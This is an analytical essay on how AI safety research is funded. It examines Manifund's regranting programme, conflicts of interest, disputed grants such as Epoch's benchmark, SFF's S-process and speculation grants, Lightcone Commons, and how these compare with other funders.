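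Li's 2013 draft of the study, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that reviewed them. It counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so to separate the effect of a related reviewer from the applicant's quality, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by equal numbers of reviewers. Permanent committee members had more influence than temporary ones, so Li could estimate the effect by comparing applicants cited by more permanent members with those cited by fewer.

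Li measured the quality of applications by counting citations to papers on the proposed work. This worked even for rejected applications, because applicants for large NIH grants have often nearly finished the research when they apply and publish it even without the grant.

Each additional permanent member related to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality would. Some of this effect was bias towards work in the reviewers' own area, but related reviewers were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. Li estimated that treating these applicants as if they had no related reviewers would lower the quality of funded research by 2 to 3 percent. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs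 of bias.

This is a reason not to ban regrantors from funding people in their own area, but it is weaker evidence on whether one expert should decide alone. A permanent NIH member shared the decision with dozens of other reviewers, which limited the effect of any favouritism, while a regrantor's bias can determine the whole grant. Citing someone's paper is also a much weaker connection than being their friend, employer or partner. If regrantors are no better informed than NIH reviewers but more biased, the small net benefit Li found could easily become a loss.

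Citations also can't measure the harm done when people are put off a field, because anyone who never applied is missing from the data. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warned that a field that looks like an "old boys club" may discourage people from joining it. The data would also miss a student who looks at a list of regrantors, sees nobody they could plausibly meet, and decides against AI safety.

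### Giving each reviewer a golden ticket

Some funders keep their committees but let each member overrule the group once per funding call. Feliciani's *Wildcard in the review panel* describes this as a "golden ticket" that a reviewer can use to choose a proposal for direct funding. It suits proposals that a reviewer finds very promising but expects the rest of the panel to mark down.

Denmark's Villum Foundation has used golden tickets in its Villum Experiment programme since 2017. Reviewers score proposals independently without knowing who the applicants are, but each can also pick one winner regardless of the other scores. Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* announced a project to examine how this affects the research that gets funded. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that government agencies try golden tickets too.

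Enthusiasm for the idea exceeds the evidence that it works. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed randomised experiments on live peer review and described the causal research as limited. At Villum, it would also be hard to tell whether unusual projects were funded because of the tickets or because reviewers couldn't see applicants' names.

A golden ticket is a more cautious form of delegation than a regranting budget. The reviewer has read a batch of competing proposals and can use the ticket to fund the best one that the panel would reject. A regrantor may see one proposal at a time, with nothing to compare it to. Villum also hides applicants' identities from reviewers with golden tickets, while regrantors are supposed to use what they know about people. Regranting is better when the best candidate would never have applied to the panel.

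The US National Science Foundation had a related scheme that let its staff fund exploratory research without the usual peer review. According to the Good Science Project, an evaluation judged it highly successful at producing transformative results. Staff could commit up to 5 percent of the agency's budget this way but used only about 0.6 percent. As with the Future Fund's idle regrantors, some people given the power to decide alone do not want it or do not have time to use it.

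## What can go wrong when one person controls a grant?

ARPA-E's directors and Villum's reviewers exercise discretion within a larger system of experts, but a Manifund regrantor can often decide alone, with Manifund's review as the only required check. One person's conflict of interest, mistake or lack of time can therefore affect the whole grant.

### Funding your own organisation

Manifund's clearest conflict of interest is a $250,000 regrant to AI Frontiers, an online magazine about AI safety. The regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, runs the Center for AI Safety, and the magazine is one of the Center's projects. The Manifund proposal, *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, lists Hendrycks and two colleagues as the team. They wanted the money for writers, an editor, a project manager and marketing. Hendrycks later became the magazine's editor-in-chief.

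Manifund asks regrantors how they decided on an amount and whether they have any conflicts of interest. Hendrycks wrote that he had reviewed a budget and, under conflicts of interest, "I will be advising this project." The budget came from his own organisation, a closer connection that he didn't hide, since anyone could see it in the team description. The connection still matters because a regrantor is supposed to question the applicant's budget on the donor's behalf.

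Richardson thought the money was reasonably spent and was impressed by the first articles, but objected that the grant made poor use of regranting. Donors who trust Hendrycks because they value the Center's work can give to the Center directly. The reason to give him a regranting budget is that other donors may value his ability to find good work elsewhere, and the AI Frontiers grant did nothing for them.

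Hendrycks replied that his older WMDP grant would be a fairer example. That is a good answer to anyone who doubted that AI Frontiers would succeed, but it doesn't address Richardson's objection, because Hendrycks had close ties to WMDP too. Manifund doesn't seem to hold either grant against him, since its 2026 wish list, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, includes him among the past regrantors it would like back.

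Manifund's staff promise to examine grants to a regrantor's own project more closely, but the public page for one such grant, to AI Frontiers, doesn't show what they examined. Regrantors must also disclose romantic, professional, financial, housemate and family relationships with grantees, but they decide how much detail to give. For a $50,000 grant to Lightcone, for example, Lauren Mangla disclosed that Mangla's employer, the AI Futures Project, was working with Lightcone on new projects.

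The FTX Future Fund relied on disclosure of conflicts of interest, and its staff could refuse a grant if a conflict made them uncomfortable. A stricter programme could ban grants to anyone the regrantor knows. When the Future Fund announced its programme, a donor who already funded alignment research independently warned that such a ban would have blocked several of their most promising grants, which they had found through personal connections. The donor suggested marking such grants clearly and staking more of the regrantor's reputation on them.

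A ban on funding people they know would also have prevented some of the best grants by Manifund's regrantors, such as Evan Hubinger's to Jesse Hoogland, whom he had mentored, and Joel Becker's to Rob Long, whom he already knew. A regrantor who could fund only strangers would have to rely on written proposals, which a foundation's staff can read just as well.

It makes more sense to separate knowing a grantee from benefiting from the grant. Hubinger knew Hoogland well, but the money went to Hoogland's team, whereas Hendrycks's grant paid for his own organisation's work. According to a commenter on *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders declare possible conflicts at the start of a round, and the others vote on whether to exclude them from a decision.

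Manifund could adapt this for grants to a regrantor's employer, partner or housemate. The regrantor would propose the project and explain its merits, and a colleague without such ties would decide whether to fund it. This might take the colleague an hour or two, and the programme would still benefit from what the regrantor knew.

### Grants that might do harm

In January 2025 Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch wanted to try out a new benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring what AI models can do. This grant and the AI Frontiers grant together made up more than a third of the roughly $1.2 million that regrantors gave between January 2024 and March 2025.

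Aschenbrenner argued in Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI* that Epoch AI's benchmark project was worth funding because better benchmarks would help people forecast when AI will be able to automate AI research, and would give policymakers credible evidence. He kept the details confidential because Epoch didn't want others to publish the idea first. Nearly two years later, Epoch AI's *Funders* still describes the project only as "Pilot for New Benchmark".

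Richardson worried that a new benchmark might speed up AI development. Companies teach models to reason partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This requires tasks that a computer can score reliably, and Richardson thought the shortage of them was one of the biggest obstacles to faster progress. A new benchmark could supply such tasks or show developers how to make more. Richardson cited FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch. OpenAI had sole access to all but a held-back portion, and presumably expected to gain something, if only publicity.

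Epoch AI accepts that many of its projects may advance AI. Its staff disagree about whether faster progress is good, and the organisation stays neutral. It chooses projects to improve public understanding, which it argues is worth the side effects. In Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, a regrantor who gave Epoch a separate grant also expected its work to help policymakers, businesses and AI safety researchers make better decisions. Governments would struggle to prepare for AI that automates research if nobody could measure how close it was.

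Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on who controls the questions. If Epoch keeps the questions private and publishes only scores, developers learn where their models are weak but can't train on the questions. If one company owns them, it can use them as it likes, while everyone else sees only the results. Richardson didn't know which arrangement Epoch had planned, so the secrecy made the possible harm hard to judge.

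The grant alone probably couldn't have done much harm or good, because Epoch had other money. Coefficient Giving had given Epoch about $13.2 million by the end of 2024, and Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 for general support in the same month as the regrant. Aschenbrenner noted that none of Epoch's other funding was for this project. Richardson wondered whether that meant Epoch's leaders thought the project was less valuable than their other work.

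When Austin Chen approved the grant, he acknowledged that the write-up was sparser than Manifund would like. He praised Epoch's record and mentioned the "considerable deference" that Manifund gives its regrantors, but he didn't discuss in his public comment whether the benchmark might speed up AI. Aschenbrenner had declared no conflicts of interest, although he planned to spend some time mentoring the project. He had said so in the description, and perhaps didn't think that mentoring counted.

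A quick review can catch problems that are visible in a proposal, such as an illegal payment or a plan to publish instructions for making a dangerous virus. Beckstead and colleagues reported that the Future Fund's three-day screen stopped a small number of grants that looked harmful or inappropriate. They thought it might also have stopped good grants when the staff were unsure about the risks. But no reviewer can settle in three days whether benchmarks do more harm than good, since people who have worked on AI safety for years still disagree about it.

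A reviewer can at least recognise a disputed case and ask for help. According to Manifund, in 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 grants whose overall effect was disputed. Manifund could consult a similar panel about a few grants a year without delaying the rest. Finding independent advisers would be harder, because past Manifund regrantors run two of the panel's four publicly named members, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI.

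Fast payments are also hard to reverse. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher because of public statements it found objectionable. By then, the researcher had received one of the Fund's faster grants.

Some critics object to the regrantors themselves. The *Opinionated Review* called Aschenbrenner a bad choice because many people think he has encouraged a race to build powerful AI. It made a similar complaint about Tamay Besiroglu, who left Epoch to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work across the economy. A Manifund staff member replied that Manifund was less pessimistic about AI than the critic, and suggested judging regrantors by their grants "rather than their vibe", though Besiroglu hadn't made any yet. A donor who wants AI development to slow down still has reason to check the regrantors' views before choosing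 which of them to fund.

### Do regrantors fund people they already know?

Regranting relies on personal networks, so it may favour applicants who already have the right contacts. Weinberg wrote in 2023 that much of the unhappiness with AI safety funding came from how hard it was to get money without good connections in the San Francisco Bay Area. She attributed the shortage of British regrantors mainly to Manifund being based in the Bay Area.

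Nobody can say how large the bias is, because Manifund's dashboard doesn't show where grantees live, what they did before or whether the regrantor already knew them. Some grants did go far from California. In the 2025 cycle, regrantors gave about $5,000 in travel grants for New Zealand's first AI safety conference and another $5,000 to Safe AI Germany. Becker gave much more, $223,000, to Lyptus and its founder in Australia, but that was one regrantor funding one team.

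In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker guessed that regrantors first came across most funded projects outside Manifund's site. This could be true even though regrantors initiated few grants in 2023, because they may already know people who apply through an open call. Hoogland applied that way, and his main funder had been his mentor.

Public proposals give people without contacts a chance, since anyone can post one and any regrantor can read it, but there is no guarantee that one will. The *Opinionated Review* complained that Manifund doesn't warn applicants of this or tell them how many proposals succeed. Its author, who had maintained a list of AI safety funders for several years, looked through the open proposals and estimated that about two thirds had no funding and around half of the rest had only part of what they needed.

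The Manifund staff member answered that applicants can judge their chances by looking at the front page, and that other funders don't show unsuccessful proposals at all. Manifund is more open than those funders, but proposals that are still collecting money are a poor guide to the final success rate, which Manifund could easily calculate.

Manifund has considered a referral scheme and a database of everyone in AI safety, which language models would search for people who should apply. These could help researchers who are shy or live far from the main offices. The database would still miss people outside the field, whom the Future Fund's open call also struggled to attract.

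Manifund could start measuring the problem by asking regrantors, on the form they fill in, where the grantee works and whether they knew the grantee before the proposal. After a year, it could compare how much money went to strangers and to acquaintances. If it also asked about rejected applicants, it could see whether acquaintances were more likely to get funded.

### Should regrantors be anonymous?

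The Future Fund published a list of its public regrants but kept the regrantors' names secret. In July 2022 a commenter called quinn asked for a list of names and email addresses, sorted by subject. Jeff Kaufman replied that regrantors were supposed to use knowledge they already had, and guessed that a public list would overwhelm them with requests. Ryan Carey thought it would also make the system easy to game and leave it vulnerable to individual regrantors funding harmful projects. With a public list, an applicant whom nine regrantors had refused could go straight to a tenth. (This is the unilateralist's curse again, with the applicant doing the searching.)

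A commenter called Gavin worried that an applicant could read a regrantor's whole blog to design the perfect proposal for them. He also worried about flattery. Colleagues in effective altruism are often friends, and a named regrantor might start to suspect that every new acquaintance wanted money. A former grantmaker told him this was partly why they left the role. Another commenter, Linch, wasn't sure the problem was worse than the usual competition for jobs, advice and introductions. Gavin thought it probably was, because listening to applicants is a grantmaker's job.

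Becker, one of Manifund's publicly named regrantors, had expected people to treat him differently once he had money to give, but he noticed only a slight change and felt able to deal with it. His budget was $50,000, though, and people may try harder to impress someone with $400,000.

Gavin accepted that secrecy could hide nepotism and weaken accountability, but he thought these risks were smaller. They look larger now, given the second-hand reports of favouritism that Young repeated in 2026. Outsiders can't check these reports against the Fund's list of grants, which doesn't show who recommended each one. Richardson, by contrast, could criticise the AI Frontiers grant in public because Hendrycks's name was on it.

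Secrecy also makes it harder for strangers to apply. In October 2022, Carson Jones asked in a comment on the Future Fund's announcement whether people who needed money could approach regrantors, and suspected from the secrecy that they couldn't, but nobody replied. Someone with friends in the field could presumably find out who had a budget. Gavin pointed out that everyone else had been able to apply through the open call, which had closed by then.

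As a compromise, he suggested that regrantors anonymously publish what they were looking for, with a form for applicants. Strangers could then apply without knowing whom to flatter. The Fund could have published the regrantors' names when the programme ended, so that people could check for favouritism.

Grantees may have better reasons than regrantors to stay anonymous. EA Funds, the organisation behind the Long-Term Future Fund, stopped requiring public reports on its grants after several people said the reports kept them from applying. A comment on *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* gives the example of someone who needs money for mental health support and doesn't want that widely known. Manifund has recommended the Long-Term Future Fund, among other funders, to applicants who want to stay anonymous. The fund announced in August 2026 that it was closing, though a successor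 called the Transformative AI Fund now takes applications.

A regranting programme could handle some grants that need secrecy itself by publishing the regrantor's name, the amount and a general purpose without identifying the grantee. For projects like Epoch's, which need secrecy only until they launch, the programme could set a deadline for publishing the full explanation. Chen expected Epoch to post more after the benchmark came out, but the project's page still has only the original short description.

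### Idle budgets and silence

Regrantors can also let applicants down by doing too little, and some in both programmes made no grants. Replying to the *Opinionated Review*, the Manifund staff member agreed that regrantors were less active than they should be, and added that many grants had historically gone out in the last months of the year. An applicant who posted in March might therefore have waited until December for an answer without knowing why, although grants went out more steadily in the 2025 cycle.

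Operators have mostly responded with incentives, such as the Future Fund's expiry date for budgets. In the first weeks of the 2023 programme, Manifund added $50,000 each to the budgets of Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, who had both been approaching people and reading applications. This gives active regrantors more money, but it doesn't get the others to read applications. The *Opinionated Review* suggested that regrantors describe the work they want to fund, so that a language model could pick a few suitable proposals for them each week. That would suit busy experts, who now have to search the site or wait for applicants to contact them.

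Follow-up may suffer even when regrantors are active. Manifund asks them for only five hours a month, or 75 hours over the five quarters of the 2025 cycle. At that rate, Neel Nanda, who made 22 grants in the cycle, would have had about three and a half hours for each, including the time to find and assess it, and Ryan Kidd, who made 38, would have had two. Both may work much longer than Manifund asks, and a $500 travel grant needs little follow-up. Manifund argued in 2025 that regrantors can support grantees more closely than foundation staff, who are responsible for hundreds of grants and often too busy to help, but a grantee with a year-long project still may not get regular mentoring.

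Manifund's staff could take over the simplest part by writing to every grantee after a year to ask what happened. At 15 minutes per grant, the 146 grants from the 2025 cycle would take less than 40 hours.

One of Becker's grantees, commenting on his essay, praised Manifund's staff as prompt and recalled other funders who had paid nine months late. Applicants who never hear from a regrantor have less reason to write about it and may not want to annoy people who could fund them later, so a lack of public complaints isn't very reassuring.

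The Future Fund's open call promised applicants a decision. One applicant, who had heard nothing for months and had only a no-reply address, mentioned this in a comment under the Fund's June 2022 update, and a team member got in touch. On Manifund, by contrast, no particular regrantor is responsible for answering a proposal. When a proposal closes without funding, the site could tell the applicant how many regrantors had opened it. The applicant might then change the plan if several had read it and passed, or send the same proposal elsewhere if none had.

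## How does regranting compare with other ways of funding AI safety?

Applicants whom every regrantor ignores can now apply to more funders than they could in 2023. Like regranting, some newer programmes let individuals make quick grants on their own, and one makes hundreds of small grants. Regrantors therefore have to offer something that these funders don't.

### Staff who choose the grants

Coefficient Giving's staff mostly find grants through their own research. They also run open calls for training, events and other support for the field, and promise decisions within three months. Since September 2026, people who want to start an AI safety organisation have been able to apply to Coefficient's Project Tailwind, whose smallest grants are $200,000, about 15 times Manifund's average regrant. According to Manifund's funder bulletin, none of the other four funders that expected to give $100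 million or more in 2026 had an open call for AI safety work on 1 November.

In September Coefficient also handed its funding for career changes to BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people in AI safety. BlueDot had given away only about $12,000 before 2026. By 1 November it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly twice what Manifund's regrantors gave between 2023 and July 2026. Most were Rapid Grants, which average about $3,000. Applying for one takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. Its grants for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity average about $59,000, and decisions take 12 days.

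BlueDot's Rapid Grants compete directly with small regrants. They now cover expenses like the conference trip that Ryan Kidd supported with a $502 regrant, and BlueDot can tell applicants how long they will probably wait. But applicants still need to have a plan and ask for money, whereas a regrantor can encourage people who wouldn't otherwise apply. Joel Becker persuaded three such people to seek funding.

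### Part-time managers and a one-person fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, relied on part-time experts, as regranting does, but did not give them personal budgets. Its managers mostly worked in the field and voted on proposals together. According to EA Funds, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025.

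In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), one departing manager wrote that the fund closed partly because its managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Some of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to politics, also created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. The manager had started to avoid grants that would be hard for the Centre to handle. Manifund is subject to many of the same laws, but it exists to make unusual grants and presumably has less reputation to protect.

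EA Funds replaced the fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. It makes early grants, typically below $150,000, to individuals and organisations. It aims to answer applicants within six to eight weeks, but according to its application form, answers currently take longer. None of its grants had appeared in the public database by 1 November, and it has promised its first quarterly report before the end of the year.

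Jueyan Zhang does most of the work at AISTOF, the multi-donor fund for urgent gaps. Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, started the fund in 2023. It has about one full-time member of staff and has made more than 150 grants. In practice, it works much like a single regrantor with a budget of tens of millions of dollars. Outsiders can't easily judge Zhang's choices because Manifund's Trace database has individual records for only 9 percent of AISTOF's estimated giving. AISTOF also has no application form, so Manifund advises applicants to post a proposal on its own site and hope that Zhang sees it.

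### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks several experts to serve as temporary recommenders but doesn't require them to agree. They estimate how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant. In this "S-process" (the S stands for simulation), software uses the estimates to work out where the money would go if the funder followed different recommenders (SFF, 2025).

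Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, are considering three projects: Alpha, Beta and Gamma. The table shows how much good each recommender thinks a dollar would do at each project, on a scale from 0 to 10. Both think Alpha could use at most $100,000, and Beta and Gamma at most $50,000 each.

| Where the money goes | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 to Alpha | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
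| Second $50,000 to Alpha | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| First $50,000 to Beta | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| First $50,000 to Gamma | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |

The software lets Ana and Ben take turns giving a small sum to whatever they value most at that point. If the funder lets each of them direct $50,000, Ana gives all of hers to Beta and Ben gives all of his to Alpha. Beta gets $50,000 even though Ben thinks it is worthless. A committee that averaged their scores would have spent all $100,000 on Alpha.

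Suppose the funder then gives Ana and Ben another $50,000 each. Ben funds Gamma, his next choice. Ana's next choice is Alpha, which Ben has already given $50,000, so she gives it a second $50,000. Alpha ends up with $100,000, and Beta and Gamma with $50,000 each. A committee with $200,000 would now make the same grants. Letting people choose separately matters most when there isn't enough money to fund every project that somebody likes.

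SFF's software also includes a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which averages everyone's values much as the imaginary committee does. It accounted for $3.6 million of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025 and $10.4 million of the $63.1 million in 2026.

Individual recommenders and the average can come to very different conclusions. In 2025, the research group PIBBSS got a recommendation for $1,014,000. A panel of three recommenders, the Freedom Track, supplied $1,002,000 of this and the averaged recommender supplied nothing. The averaged recommender supplied most of FAR.AI's $919,000. (Both organisations had to find matching donations to collect most of the money.)

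In the S-process, the funder decides last. Oliver Habryka, who helped design the process, gave two reasons for this in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation published by Chen. Funders can see what their money would buy before they commit it, and they can check whether recommenders are gaming the system, for instance by marking down a popular project in the hope that somebody else will pay for it. This is funder chicken again, but the funder can respond by sending less money through that recommender.

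The process is slow, with a round usually taking six to eight months from announcement to recommendations (SFF, 2026). The main 2026 round closed to applicants on 22 April and published its results on 30 September. Its 12 recommenders had more than 200 applications to consider. Each was supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*), or about nine minutes per application. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, spent longer than that, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time.

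### Speculation grants

SFF makes speculation grants, which are very similar to regrants, to cover the long wait. About 40 speculators have budgets averaging $500,000, and each can approve a grant alone. In 2025 they gave about $7.7 million to organisations that later appeared in the main round's results. That is nearly four times what Manifund's regrantors gave in their 2025 cycle, so SFF probably runs the largest current programme of this kind, although it doesn't call it regranting.

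The main difference is how speculators earn bigger budgets. SFF (2025) gives the example of Alice, who has $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant, leaving her with $150,000. In the next main round, the recommenders estimate that the grant did as much good as $33,000 of the best-spent money in that round. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the programme, has set aside enough money to refill budgets at three times this value. Alice therefore gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 to give away.

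If the recommenders had valued the grant at only $10,000, she would have got $30,000 back and ended up with $180,000. At this rate, she breaks even on a $50,000 grant if the recommenders value it as much as about $16,700 of the best-spent money. The multiplier can change from round to round because Tallinn chooses the total.

This is a clearer rule than Manifund's practice of giving more money to regrantors whose grants look exciting. It still measures what other experts think a few months later rather than what the project achieved, so a speculator who wants a bigger budget has an incentive to fund whatever the next recommenders will like. SFF tells speculators they may ignore this incentive. SFF doesn't generally track what grantees do afterwards, so it can't easily correct the scores once results come in.

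SFF's figures offer a rough check on how often the two groups agree. Of the $7.7 million, only about $590,000 went beyond what the main round thought those organisations should get, and all of that excess went to seven organisations that the round still wanted to fund to some extent. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the published list leaves out applicants that got nothing from the main round, which would be the speculators' worst misses by this measure.

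Speculators can approve a grant within a week, though most applicants hear back in a few weeks to a month. Payment then usually takes about 20 working days, but sometimes takes several months. An applicant who misses the main deadline can still receive a grant from a speculator. But SFF doesn't fund individuals unless they have a fiscal sponsor, so the physics graduate in the earlier example would need one before applying.

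An operator can quickly take this freedom away. According to Habryka, SFF blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations partway through its 2026 round, which affected about 25 groups that had been counting on the money. He guessed that the delayed grants totalled between $3 million and $10 million. Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, a separate company that works with SFF on its grants, later acknowledged that the round had caused confusion and delays. He also said the company had not facilitated some applications that SFF's evaluators wanted to fund.

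### Lightcone Commons

Habryka said this decision pushed him to start his own platform. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes it as a version of the S-process that any suitable funder can join. Evaluators rank projects, and funders can follow the evaluators they trust, choose projects themselves or do both. By November, the platform had 15 evaluators, including Scott Alexander, Lundin and the Manifund regrantor Richard Ngo.

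Funders who like the same project split its cost in proportion to their total giving budgets. Suppose two funders have equal budgets, and the first would give a project up to $100,000 while the second would give up to $150,000. They each pay $50,000 of the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone. Because software divides the cost, funders have less reason to wait for someone else to pay.

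Evaluators don't have to read every application, unlike SFF's recommenders, who have to at least skim them all. Evaluators also earn 2 percent of the money that funders send through them. If the first round gives away $45 million, as the platform expects, they could earn up to $900,000, or an average of $60,000 each. The true figure will be lower, because some funders choose projects themselves and large funders pay reduced fees. Manifund's regrantors, by contrast, are apparently volunteers. Paying evaluators should get more of them to read applications, but like the Future Fund's payments, it rewards them for directing more money.

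Lightcone Commons includes regranting. A funder can give a budget to a "direct grantor", who makes grants immediately and has the budget refilled from any award the project receives in the next round. Suppose a direct grantor pays a project $10,000 and the project is then awarded $30,000 in the round. The first $10,000 refills the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $20,000. If the project is awarded nothing, the grantor has $10,000 less to give, unless a funder refills part of it.

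A direct grantor who accurately predicts which projects the evaluators will like can therefore use the same money repeatedly. With monthly rounds, which the platform is aiming for, a $100,000 budget could fund up to $1.2 million of grants a year. A grantor who likes projects that the evaluators don't will run out after the first $100,000. The arrangement works well for getting money out quickly, but less well for backing ideas that most experts dislike.

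No funder or evaluator can block anyone else's grant on the platform. This protects unusual projects but exposes the platform to the unilateralist's curse, since a harmful project can get money if just one funder is enthusiastic about it. SFF has at least consulted outside organisations about disputed grants, though in a round that went badly in other ways.

Recommendations from the first round were due around 23 October. By 1 November the platform had not published a list of grants, though Manifold Markets had announced that it would receive $275,000. Habryka's earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, had a similar design. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the programme aimed to answer most applicants within 60 days and let a few evaluators pay urgent applicants sooner.

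### What else Manifund has tried

Manifund started with an impact market, and its founders would still like to make one work. In its first round, investors bought shares in small forecasting projects, and judges later decided what the results were worth. Excluding one project funded mostly by its founder's family, investors put in about $26,000 for work that the judges valued at roughly $21,000 to $31,000.

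The prices didn't work well. One founder sold his whole project for too little, while another demanded so much that he raised nothing. American rules restricted who could invest, so there weren't many buyers to correct such mistakes. Because the organisers wanted to learn something within months, the judges sometimes had to price a project's prospects instead of its results. For example, a class on effective altruism might matter because a student invents a vaccine 20 years later, long after the judges had to set a price.

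Austin Chen has since concluded that small impact markets aren't worth the complication. They need people with an investor's judgement, who are scarce, and a lot of coordination for very little money. He also thinks founders can get most of the benefits by starting ordinary companies and selling real shares, as Equistamp did. He still considers impact markets the best way to coordinate philanthropy at a large scale, though nobody signed up for a session he offered on them at a conference in 2026.

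In retroactive funding, a donor pays for work after seeing the results, so they don't have to predict whether it will succeed. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept human correction, had paid $75,000 in such prizes by the end of September 2026. But the physics graduate couldn't pay her rent with a prize she might win next year. The fund also gives ordinary grants, and in the first round it awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

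In 2024 Manifund used quadratic funding to divide money among projects for the effective altruism community. Under this method, many small donors count for more than one large donor. The organiser scores each project by adding up the square roots of its donations and squaring the total, then divides a matching pot in proportion to the scores. A project with 100 donations of $1 scores (100 × 1)² = 10,000, while one with a single donation of $100 scores 10² = 100. Both raised $100, but the first gets 100 times as much from the pot. This makes much more sense for a popular newsletter or meeting space than for a new research idea that only a few people understand.

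Manifund also cites Fast Grants as a model. The economist Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe and the biologist Patrick Hsu launched it in April 2020 to fund covid-19 research. They promised scientists an answer within 48 hours, and a panel of scientists reviewed the applications. Fast Grants is therefore evidence that funders can decide quickly with a short form and willing reviewers, without giving any individual their own budget.

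Manifund has continued to use its regrantors in other programmes. Three were the first reviewers for grantmaking.ai's $1 million round, which funded 33 of 581 applications. Marcus Abramovitch leads the $500,000 Falcon Fund, which mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide in about a week. Regranting is much easier to run on a small scale than a market, because it needs only one donor and one person with good judgement, while a market needs buyers, sellers and somebody who will pay for success years later.

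### Which projects suit which funder

The table compares the main options, mostly using Manifund's figures from 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Who decides | Usual grant | Time to decision | What it publishes | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrantors | One regrantor, subject to a veto | Median about $6,500 | Can be under a week once a regrantor recommends it; typical wait unknown | Proposals, amounts and most reasons | Anyone |
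| SFF speculation grants | One speculator | Unknown; organisations got $10,000 to $520,000 in 2025 | Often a few weeks to a month | Amounts, if the main round also funds the project | Organisations, or individuals with a sponsor |
| AISTOF | Apparently Zhang | About $100,000 through Manifund | Unknown | Few individual grants | No open application |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | BlueDot | About $3,000 | 5 days on average | Incomplete list | People working on AI safety or biosecurity |
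| Transformative AI Fund | Full-time staff | $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer | No grants yet | Anyone |
| Lightcone Commons | Funders, advised by evaluators | Unknown | About two months after the deadline | No first-round results yet | Anyone it can legally pay |
| SFF main round | Two funders, advised by 12 recommenders | Average about $549,000 | About five months after the deadline | Amounts, without reasons | Organisations, or individuals with a sponsor |
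| Coefficient Giving | Staff | Average $1.8 million in 2025 | Within three months for open calls; otherwise unknown | Incomplete list | Anyone eligible for an open call |

Someone who needs $500 for a conference should probably try BlueDot first. A regrantor has the advantage when the idea is half-formed, when the person hasn't thought of asking for money, or when the main evidence in their favour is something only a colleague would know. Regrantors' role is narrower than it was in 2023, because applicants with a clear plan and a small budget now have faster and more predictable options.

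A new organisation that needs $100,000 and can wait two months might apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which doesn't require an introduction. Lightcone Commons or SFF's main round is better for an established group with one passionate supporter and several sceptics, since the sceptics can't outvote the supporter. AISTOF suits a company that needs investment quickly, if it can reach Zhang. Coefficient is the natural choice for a team that needs several million dollars over several years, or a founder willing to build something that Coefficient's staff already think the field lacks.

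Prizes and other retroactive payments suit only work that is cheap enough to do without a grant and easy to judge once finished.

### Early grants as signals

A small grant can help a project most by getting larger funders to look at it. SFF guarantees a place in its main round only to applicants who have a speculation grant, and more than 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. PIBBSS received $20,000 from speculators before SFF recommended about 50 times as much in the 2025 round. SFF also publishes what it would recommend with another $5 million, so that other donors can fund those projects.

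On Manifund, the signal to other funders is informal. For example, after Neel Nanda gave $8,000 for Gavin Leech's review, Chen's post about it brought in $5,000 from Coefficient. A funder that gives away $1 million at a time gains little from a regrantor's $8,000, but the regrantor's explanation of the grant can save its staff an afternoon.

A regrantor's support is a stronger signal if the regrantor often says no. In the earlier example, a fifth of projects are good, and a reviewer approves 30 percent of good projects and 5 percent of bad ones, so a project with that reviewer's support has a 60 percent chance of being good. If the reviewer instead approved 90 percent of good projects and 70 percent of bad ones, the chance would be only 24 percent, barely better than the 20 percent from picking at random. Larger funders should therefore ignore, as a signal, donations from regrantors who add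 small sums to almost everything they see.

SFF warns that a speculation grant can also damage an applicant's reputation if the main round later rates it poorly, although the applicant keeps the money.

### The case for full-time grantmakers

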